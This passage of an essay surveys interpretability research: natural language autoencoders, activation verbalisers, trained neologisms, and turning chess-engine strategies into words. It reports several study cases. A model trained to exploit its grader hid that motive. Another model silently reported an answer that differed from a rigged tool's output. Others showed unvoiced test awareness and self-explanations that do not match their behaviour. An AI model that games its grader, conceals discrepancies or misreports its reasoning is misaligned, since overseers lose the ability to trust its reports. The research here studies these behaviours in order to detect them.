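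After the warm start, the two parts train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which gradually adjusts its weights so that the activation it predicts from a text moves closer to the target. The verbaliser is harder to train and needs reinforcement learning, because its output is made of separate words, which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts. In the versions for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor predicts the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to better predictions more likely. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used eight descriptions per activation and 256 activations per step, for 500 steps.

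Nothing in the reconstruction objective requires readable English. The two copies could agree on a private code, and in some early runs without a warm start the text turned into garble while the reconstructions improved. To discourage this, the verbaliser's reward includes a penalty:

reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − *β* × (average of log(*p*/*p*₀)).

For each token that the verbaliser writes, *p* is the probability it now gives to that token, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave right after the warm start. The average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A token whose probability has not changed costs nothing. One that has gone from 0.001 to 0.5 contributes log 500, or about 6.2. The weight *β* can be small, and Bazzani and Mossing set it to 0.01. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took a logarithm of the reconstruction error, which they now think may not have helped.)

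The penalty seems to have kept the descriptions from becoming a private code. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled the snippets, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. A private code would probably not have survived translation. However, the prose got steadily worse during training, and much of it is padding. The LessWrong post *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small length penalty cut the text by about 40% with little loss.

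### How much comes back

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the score from the reconstruction test. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the test set consists of (1, 5), (5, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 5). The mean is (3, 3), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8 from it. From the four descriptions, the reconstructor produces (1, 4), (4, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 4). The squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 2, so the average is 2, and

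FVE = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

An average error of 5.2 would have given an FVE of 0.35, which is about what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured after the warm start (0.3 to 0.4). By the end of training, the measured FVE had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These scores are high for a few sentences of text, but they can make the reconstructions seem more accurate than they are. FVE is based on squared errors, so at an FVE of 0.75 the typical distance between the guess and the truth is still half of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the text and always guessed the mean. The scores are also hard to compare across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of how informative the text was.

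### Rhymes, Russian and a rigged tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present several case studies, each with a check beyond reading the text. In the first, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

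This intervention test is convenient because the experimenter edits English instead of choosing a feature. But half is a modest success rate, and some of the altered lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the plan. The mouse rhymes also have a simpler explanation, which is that a vector made from text about mice may make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan.

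Another experiment addresses that objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the resulting difference to the activation, odd numbers became much more common. Adding a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the vector must have acted on something earlier than the choice of answer. The behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

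The case of the Russian replies is more convincing because it led researchers to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA text referred to Russian well before the model had written any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Five such conversations, each with a different language, showed the same pattern, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to represent the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

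In the last of these cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA text, the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate trace of the model's features supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the one for 92. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model misreported the result, so the researchers did not conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

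They use the method mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then check in other ways, and this is sensible because the descriptions contain many false details. It also means that the case studies are a selection, so they show that the text can lead to a true finding but not how many leads failed.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Five tests with known answers give more systematic evidence. In some, a judge tries to recover a user's traits or a text's category from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some rose only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on the classification test, so most of its ability there came from the warm start or from what the model could already do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the whole text would probably do well on all five tests.

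Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where the original text would not be enough. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations apparently held information about the writers that it could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions, so a stronger model could infer this information from the text. The warm-start summaries also came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the verbaliser may have learned some of that model's skill at guessing from them.

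Scores rose on every test in the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions revealed less about a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, even as the reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace details useful to a reader with others that help the reconstructor more.

The most practical use so far is auditing models before release. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in the text that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. In one safety test the figure was 16%, although the model never said it suspected a test. The rates changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld object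 that a state that only registered how artificial the prompts looked would produce the same changes.

Anthropic also tested whether an automated auditor could find a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. With NLAs, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without them, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer, and an NLA for a later layer described particular habits but not the motive that connected them.

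### One model reading another

In an NLA, the translator is a copy of the source system. This takes a lot of computation for large models, and it is impossible for a program such as AlphaZero, which has no language. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead uses a single language model as the translator for several source systems. Each layer of each source system needs its own adapter, a small network that converts activations into vectors the translator can process as if they were words.

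Training has two stages. In the first, the translator stays fixed while the adapter learns to pass on enough of an activation for the translator to reproduce the text that led to it. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the translator learn to answer questions about that text, such as what a person's profession is or what a passage is about. To handle another source system, the researchers can leave the translator unchanged and train only a new adapter.

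Using a different model to read the activations lowered scores only slightly. On a measure of how close the answers came in meaning to the correct ones, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.379 when reading Llama's activations, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another company, scored 0.369. With only a new adapter, the score was 0.346. Methods that insert activations without any training scored below zero. Qwen3-4B also read activations from a model with 34 billion parameters, more than eight times its own size, and scored 0.377.

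A check on these results removed the activations but kept the translator's added weights (the adapter). The translator still did fairly well on classification questions, evidently because it had learned what the answers tend to look like. It did much worse on facts and summaries, where the answer had to come from the activation. The stronger results on facts are therefore better evidence of whether the adapter works.

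All the source systems were language models, and the inputs were at most 64 tokens long. Someone could build an adapter for AlphaZero, and the first stage might still work, with the translator learning to write down the board position. But the second stage would need correct answers to questions about AlphaZero's reasons, which the chess researchers did not have.

### Familiar concepts

These methods have mostly described the context (the topic, the genre, the likely next words), plans such as a rhyme, and suspicions about tests and graders. They have also revealed secret words, authors' traits, and answers that a model had worked out in advance. None of the studies reports a concept new to people. The explanation of the Russian replies was a discovery about Opus 4.6, but it used a familiar idea, that of a user whose first language is Russian. Even the hidden motive in the auditing test came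 from documents that researchers had invented.

Hardly anyone has used these tools to look for new concepts, so the results so far are weak evidence against them. The tests need known answers, which limits them to concepts people can already name. The activations also come mostly from ordinary human text, where there may be fewer new concepts to find than in games that AlphaZero played against itself. OpenAI noted in 2023 that some of GPT-2's neurons might stand for concepts that people have no words for, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons.

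One result suggests that verbalisers can describe vectors that no text produced, as they would have to do with AlphaZero's. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and seldom named the subtracted word. But the completing word, too, was already in the dictionary, so the result doesn't show whether verbalisers can describe concepts that have no word yet.

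Anything unfamiliar in an activation may lie in the 20 to 40% of the variance that the text fails to recover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. They give the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. The unrecovered variance may also be mostly noise. In principle, training the verbaliser and reconstructor together could produce a new term for whatever is left, because only the reconstructor has to decode the text. The penalty that keeps the text readable discourages this.

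## The case for new words and two-way conversation

Describing an unfamiliar concept in existing English tends to turn it into the nearest familiar one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) therefore argue that people and models need new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. One of their examples is a neuron that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. It became known as the "sentiment neuron", a label that encourages people to assume it responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would instead write "sentimentₘ", with *m* for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

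A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. English has no word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table, because nobody would use it twice. "Thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" is specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse. On this view, a full account of a network's arithmetic is too specific, like a word for the chairs, and a table of its test scores is too general, like "thing".

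The obvious objection to coining new words is that enough old words can describe anything. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true but reply that such descriptions would be long and hard to combine. If people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, they would hardly have come up with "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but people may not need them to learn a concept. If a long paragraph can explain a machine concept, a chess player can learn it from the paragraph, and the new word only saves time afterwards.

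### Adding one word to a model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. Neologism learning adds one new token and trains only that token's embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

One of their words stood for one-sentence answers. The new token's embedding started as a copy of the one for "accurate". For each training example, they added the request "Give me a ___ answer" to a question, with the new token in the gap, and paired this prompt with a one-sentence answer and the model's usual long one. Training on 2,100 such examples adjusted the embedding to make the short answer more likely and the long one less likely. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when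 the new word is absent.

For each example, training minimises

−log σ(*β*(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)) − log σ(*βr*⁺).

Here *r*⁺ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the wanted reply has become since training began, and *r*⁻ is the same quantity for the usual reply. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* is a constant. The first term rewards a wider gap between *r*⁺ and *r*⁻. Training could widen the gap by making both replies less likely, as long as the usual one fell further, so the second term rewards a rise in the probability of the wanted reply.

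To score a word, Hewitt and colleagues compute how far it moves the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples for short answers averaged 90. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's answers averaged 54 words, closing 105% of the gap ((787 − 54)/(787 − 90)). Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, the average share of the gap closed was 92%.

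The researchers had produced the training examples by asking another model for them in English, so all seven concepts already had English descriptions. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with English instructions, using Mistral 7B. A new word for answers suited to young schoolchildren closed 69% of the gap, and the English instruction closed 86%. For short answers, both closed about 95%. In tests by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, however, an older Gemma model never kept to a requested length of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words when the request was entirely in English, but it often did when a trained word replaced "ensure".

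*Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) comes closer to the claim about old words. The researchers trained new words on definitions instead of examples. One concept, from language teaching, was recasting, in which a teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. When asked to use "recasting", Llama 3.1 8B recast 17% of the faulty sentences and openly corrected 78%. The old word apparently led the model to a more familiar kind of correction. A new word trained on eight definitions raised the share of recasts to 62%. Pasting the definitions into the prompt raised it to 94%, so a long description in old words produced the most recasts. But it also led the model to "correct" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the new word.

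### Asking what the word means

Once a model can use a new word, people can ask it to define the word, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalisation. The training doesn't teach the model to define the word, so its definition may be wrong. They check the definition with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the word in the prompt with the definition and tests whether the model behaves the same way.

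Hewitt and colleagues use the term machine-only synonyms for words that have similar effects on models but look unrelated to people. The idea came from asking Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers first took this for a negative result. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average reply fell from 43 sentences to 16, and a recipe for tiramisu shrank to little more than three ingredients. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

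To get fuller definitions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini condense the answers into a single instruction. The table shows the share of the gap that each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Condensed definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
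| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the definitions closed 83% of the gap, almost as much as the words themselves. This suggests that Gemma could explain what it had learned, but its description of wrong answers did not match the training examples. Those examples were meant to be factually false, whereas Gemma described truncated sentences and random characters, "like a digital shrug", and the condensed definition asked for a random word or string. Such replies are also wrong, and they scored higher than the training examples. Plug-in evaluation uses a single score to measure whether a definition reproduces the behaviour, so a definition of a different concept can pass.

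The definition of flattery may have come more from Gemini than from Gemma. Gemma described flattering responses once as "almost robotic" and twice as a playful way to avoid a direct reply, while complimenting the questioner. Gemini processed these answers and could have based the definition on the compliments. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar with "like", which Gemma used constantly in its answers without mentioning that the new word called for it.

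Some definitions also seem to describe the existing word that the new word was copied from. The new word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found the same problem in larger models. They trained new words to stand for reckless advice about extreme sports, starting from the word "thing". OLMo, an open model, mostly defined its word as "entity" or "object". Gemma 4's most frequent answer was "understand". Qwen did better, with "risky" and "careless" among its answers, though "imbalance" was far more common. Yet all three models identified with few errors which pieces of advice fitted the word.

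A model can thus recognise a concept well but define it badly. It can also use a word without recognising the concept. In a pilot study, Africa and Holmes trained words only through requests like "Give me a ___ answer", and in 11 of 12 cases the model fell short when tested on recognising the concept in finished answers, so they had to add training questions about the word itself. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe its word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented other words ("mutexpoitary" and "poornessily"), perhaps in failed attempts to write the new word.

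### A name or a concept?

A new word, trained as a single embedding, seems to call up a concept the model already has more reliably than it stores a new one. Sastre and Rosá trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", a fictional landmark in Montevideo. With the first word, Llama answered factual questions correctly and could make jokes and analogies about the tower. It treated the second word as the name of a prominent tower in Montevideo but made up people, dates and heights. The test was small, with only two towers and ten prompts.

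That matters less when the concept comes from the model itself. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a new word to stand for what Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma's scores later averaged 3.8 out of 5 for answers requested as "extremely good" in this sense and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Its "not good" reply to a request for tiramisu was a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so a reader can learn something about its standards from this example, though not from the new word itself, which only made it possible to request the example.

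Hewitt and colleagues moved further from human concepts with a word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, rates as more probable than a reference answer. Few people could say what makes Gemini rate an answer this way. When the prompt used the new word, 67% of the smaller model's answers qualified, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. The smaller model had evidently learned something about which answers Gemini rates highly. A person who knows the word can ask for such answers, but still doesn't know what they have in common.

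Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They would judge a word by whether people can achieve something with it, such as getting shorter answers that are still good by the model's standards. They also borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they cannot yet do alone but can do with help, which means people need a teacher to learn a new word.

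### The model as teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model itself should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, the model and a person have a long conversation, in which the model works out what the person knows and misunderstands and uses this to decide what to explain next. The person in turn comes to understand the model better. Because the model takes the initiative, the person doesn't have to think of the right question first, as users of activation oracles do.

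Their hypothetical example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It could teach a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans by giving a new concept a name such as "super_chess_37", choosing puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answering questions. The grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught had puzzles and solutions but could not ask questions.

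Language models can teach ordinary school material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a language model for teaching. After help from the supervised model, 66% of pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly, compared with 61% after help from a human tutor alone and 56% after a written hint. The five-point lead over human tutors could be due to chance. When supervisors changed the model's messages, they most often did so to adjust the pace before pupils lost patience, so the model still needed human help in judging the learner. School subjects also have textbooks and answer keys, which a machine-found concept such as "super_chess_37" would lack.

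### Ten hiking routes

Kim and colleagues treat a concept as a function *f* that assigns a value *c* to each input *x*, or to an input together with the model's output. To measure success, they have the person guess the values for new cases after the conversation. The score is the share of guesses that match *c*.

Suppose researchers coin the word "tarl" for a concept in a model that plans hikes. A route is tarl if its steepest climb comes in the first half and it passes water after the climb. A learner who doesn't know the definition guesses which of ten routes are tarl and gets five right, but isn't told the answers. The model then explains the concept, shows examples and sets a quiz. The learner picks up a simpler rule, that the steepest climb of a tarl route comes in the first half, and tries the same ten routes again.

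| Routes | Steepest climb in first half | Water after the climb | Tarl | Learner's second guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5–6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 7–8 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 9–10 | No | No | No | No |

The learner now gets eight out of ten. A formula from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, corrects this for what the learner could already do:

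gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The lesson thus produced 60% of the possible improvement. With only ten items, the score depends a good deal on luck, since someone tossing a coin would get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts. Someone who always answered "no" would get six.

Both mistakes are on routes 5 and 6, the only ones where the learner's rule and the model's concept disagree. Without those two routes, the learner would have scored perfectly despite having the wrong concept. The choice of test cases matters just as much with real explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions before and after reading its explanations. The explanations helped, but in parallel tests with language models as readers,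 the size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers constructed the questions.

The best argument for conversation over a fixed set of examples is that a teacher with a good picture of the learner could help with routes 5 and 6. It would notice from the quiz that the learner ignores water, and show two routes that differ only with respect to water.

The measure requires some way to compute *f*. For a chess concept, *f* could be a position's score on the concept vector, which would test the concept more directly than counting moves that match AlphaZero's. Where *f* is unavailable, Kim and colleagues would use practical results instead, such as a player's rating. They also suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing a method, because trials with people are expensive. But a language model can make good predictions without using the explanation. *Limitations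 of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this problem.

### Can the teacher report on itself?

Suppose the hiking model wrongly defines "tarl" for the learner as an early climb, and marks its quiz by the same rule. The learner gets full marks on the quiz but eight out of ten on the test. The test exposes the error only because its answers come from *f* rather than from the teacher's own statements.

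Mayne and colleagues tested how far models' explanations of their own answers can be trusted. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, cases such as a patient who might have heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The explanations improved the predictions by 11 to 37% of the maximum possible. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

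But depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

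Kim and colleagues respond separately to the concerns that models may lie and that they may have inaccurate self-knowledge. On lying, they argue that most current models are cooperative, so people should learn from them while they can. For high-stakes checks on models that may be deceptive, they recommend inspecting the network directly. They also suggest combining inspection with conversation in "open-model surgery", where researchers change a model's internal state while it explains what is happening, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence the researchers can see. This is plausible and would add an intervention test to the conversation, but they report no experiment that tries it.

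Ignorance is a more immediate problem than lying, since Gemma had no apparent reason to lie about "lack" or flattery. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into why they do well or badly, and compare them to native speakers who cannot state the rules of their own grammar. They suggest that the person and the model can find the rule together. The person proposes a case, the model gives its answer, and both revise their account. This seems the most defensible form of the proposal, because it relies on what the model does and doesn't need its first explanation to be true. But the proposal loses some of its original appeal, since the teacher no longer knows the subject in advance.

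A conversation is also hard to repeat. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the person's questions become part of the method, so two people may interpret the same model differently. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the end, which the person can check and others can criticise. But the report could repeat the model's mistakes. It would be more useful with a set of test cases and answers computed from *f*, so that someone outside the conversation could check whether the explanation works.

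## The case for explaining what a system does without opening it

In the hiking example, the learner's score depended only on guessing which routes the model would call tarl, not on knowing how the model decided. Some researchers think explanations of strong AI systems can work the same way. On this view, behavioural fidelity is the goal itself rather than a substitute for faithfulness, so a translation may ignore a system's internals as long as its readers can act as the system would.

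Most recent work on this idea uses chess engines, programs that choose chess moves. The strongest, Stockfish, evaluates millions of positions per second and plays far better than any person. It outputs a move, an expected line of play and a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +100 means a side's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, but Stockfish gives no reasons for the score. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucinations on the Board* that even grandmasters spend hours turning such output into plans they can use.

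There are good reasons to explain a chess engine's moves without examining how the program works. A player wants to win games, and whether a move is good depends on the rules of chess, whichever program found it. Two engines with very different designs can recommend the same move, and a coach could give the same reason for both. There may also be little to find inside the program. Stockfish chooses a move by searching a huge number of positions, so it need not contain anything that corresponds to "the king is exposed". Baker and Fan described AlphaGo's corner invasion from its games alone, and Go players could use the description. Explaining a system from its behavior also works when outsiders cannot inspect it, as with AlphaZero.

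### Commentary that sounds right

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about chess, so one could ask them to explain an engine's move. Hebbar and colleagues had six models explain moves in 325 positions for an intermediate player. They split the commentaries into small statements and checked these with chess programs. According to one example commentary, a queen move centralises the queen, attacks a bishop and prepares to invade along a file. The queen does reach the centre, but it doesn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocks the file.

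GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, got 22.0% of the checkable statements wrong. The error rates of the other models ranged from 10.8% to 55.5%. When GPT-5.4 could consult an engine and other chess tools before writing, its error rate fell to 9.2%. But its commentary still covered only 44% of the ideas in expert annotations, about the same as before, and no model covered more than 61%. So a commentary can be mostly true and still miss the point of a move. (Sound ideas that the annotators had not mentioned earned no credit, which makes these coverage figures somewhat harsh.)

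It is safer to test the commentary by letting someone play with its help and seeing how the position turns out than by asking another language model to grade it. Grading by a model doesn't solve the problem, since an earlier grading method gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims contained errors.

### Turning a game tree into advice

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, built a test of this kind for what they call strategy verbalisation. An engine's strategy is the move it would play in every possible position. A good description should be short but still let a player recover the strategy. Cui and colleagues call such a description "faithful", but they measure behavioural fidelity.

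They used chess puzzles, which last only a few moves, but the opponent typically has about 35 legal moves each turn, so the full tree of possibilities is still too large to describe. They therefore kept only the engine's best move for the solver and its three best replies for the opponent. This leaves seven moves in a puzzle that lasts three half-moves (solver, opponent, solver). They gave the pruned tree to a language model and asked for a short description in plain English.

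In one puzzle, a white rook on the square d6 is giving check to the black king. The description by o3, an OpenAI model, tells Black to capture on d6 with the king and gives an answer to each of White's three replies. For example, if White captures Black's queen, Black should recapture with a pawn. The advice is correct and easy to follow, but the description calls the rook a knight. A reader who follows the advice still plays the right moves, so a test based on play does not catch the mistake.

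To score a description, Cui and colleagues gave it to a player, had the player solve the puzzle, and converted Stockfish's evaluation of the final position into a chance of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

An equal position scores 0.5, and an advantage of 300 centipawns scores about 0.75. This is the reconstruction test applied to a strategy.

A player who knows only the main line (the best moves for both sides) may not know what to do when the opponent plays something else. In noughts and crosses, for example, someone who has learned to answer an opening move in the centre may still lose to one in the corner. Cui and colleagues therefore tested the player on three replies at each of the opponent's turns. The player had to answer all three, and the test continued from the reply the player handled worst.

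The table gives average scores on 100 puzzles. Two language models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, served both as writers and as players.

| What the player received | o3 playing | gpt-oss-120b playing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| A request to reconsider its own move | 0.698 | 0.142 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| The pruned tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| o3's text, from keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
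| o3's text, from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same text after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| o3's text, from the tree and keywords | 0.793 | 0.509 |
| gpt-oss-120b's text, from keywords | 0.519 | 0.253 |
| gpt-oss-120b's text, from the tree | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| The same text after revision | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| gpt-oss-120b's text, from the tree and keywords | 0.784 | 0.639 |
| *The engine's own moves* | *0.877* | *0.877* |

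When o3 played with the text it had first written from the tree, it closed 75% of the gap between no help and perfect play, compared with 90% when it used the tree itself. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words helps but loses information. A short text may leave out a reply or describe it too loosely to follow. Revision, however, brought o3's text level with the tree, and the weaker player did slightly better with the revised text than with the tree. Revision by gpt-oss-120b made the text worse. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, its revised text described Black's position as lost.

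Text also works better when trees are large. When Cui and colleagues raised the number of replies from one to five in that puzzle, the tree grew from three moves to 11, but the text only doubled in length. With six replies, some trees became too large for o3 to read.

The keywords were themes such as "fork" (one piece attacking two others), which came with each puzzle. They hardly helped o3 and helped the weaker player only moderately, because a theme does not specify which piece to move. A writer that received only keywords had to work out the moves itself. In the rook puzzle, both models recommended illegal captures with Black's queen, when the king had to capture the rook. The one large gain came when o3 wrote for gpt-oss-120b, and Cui and colleagues attribute it partly to o3 adding its own moves. So a concept's name is not enough for a reader to act on, even when the concept is familiar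 and the name is correct.

In a test with people, Cui and colleagues used 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Thirty students each solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solutions and ten with text written by o3.

| What the student received | Main line only | Three replies tested |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| o3's text | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| The book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
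| *The engine's own moves* | *0.722* | *0.722* |

The students did better with either kind of help. On the main line, o3's text closed 56% of the gap to perfect play, but this fell to 27% when students had to deal with other replies. The book's solutions helped slightly more in those cases, though scores varied so much between students that the difference between 0.513 and 0.531 may mean nothing. The book was also more concise. In a puzzle that begins with a queen sacrifice, it explains in one sentence that White wins the queen back with a knight fork, while o3's text goes through three replies and mistakes the captured knight for a pawn. When o3 itself played, it did better with its own kind of text than with the book's, so language models are imperfect stand-ins for human readers.

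The students had the text in front of them while they played the positions it described, so they could raise their scores by following its instructions without understanding the positions. A text made up of rules like "if White does this, do that" may be useless in the next game.

### Motifs as small programs

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead require the ideas in an explanation to hold in new positions. They write each idea, or motif, as a short computer program that takes a position and returns True or False. One example is "The player to move is ahead in material." They test a motif on two moves, one that keeps an advantage and one that loses it. A good motif should distinguish the resulting positions.

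The test uses positions from games that Stockfish continues in several ways after both the better move and the weaker move. Positive positions come from continuations of the better move that keep the advantage, and negative positions come from continuations of the weaker move. Nearby negatives begin with the better move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. They look a lot like the positives because nearly all the moves are the same.

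A language model sees four positives and four negatives when it explains the move, but no nearby negatives. Press and Golubev then test its motifs on eight new positions of each kind. The generalisation score is the lowest of three accuracies:

score = min(share of positives marked True, share of negatives marked False, share of nearby negatives marked False).

In one of their examples, White's better move is a pawn capture in the centre and the weaker one is a queen capture on the side. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is True after the first and False after the second, so it fits the positions the model was given. But a later mistake by White doesn't remove the pawn, so the motif stays True. Suppose the motif is right about all eight positives and all eight negatives, but returns True for seven of the eight nearby negatives. It would classify 17 of 24 positions correctly (71%), but its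 score would be min(1, 1, 1/8), or 12.5%. Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle. The nearby negatives serve the same purpose as routes 5 and 6 in the hiking example.

When simply asked for general chess ideas, language models mostly produced brittle motifs. One from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5. Across 100 positions from master games, Fable 5 averaged 3.1%.

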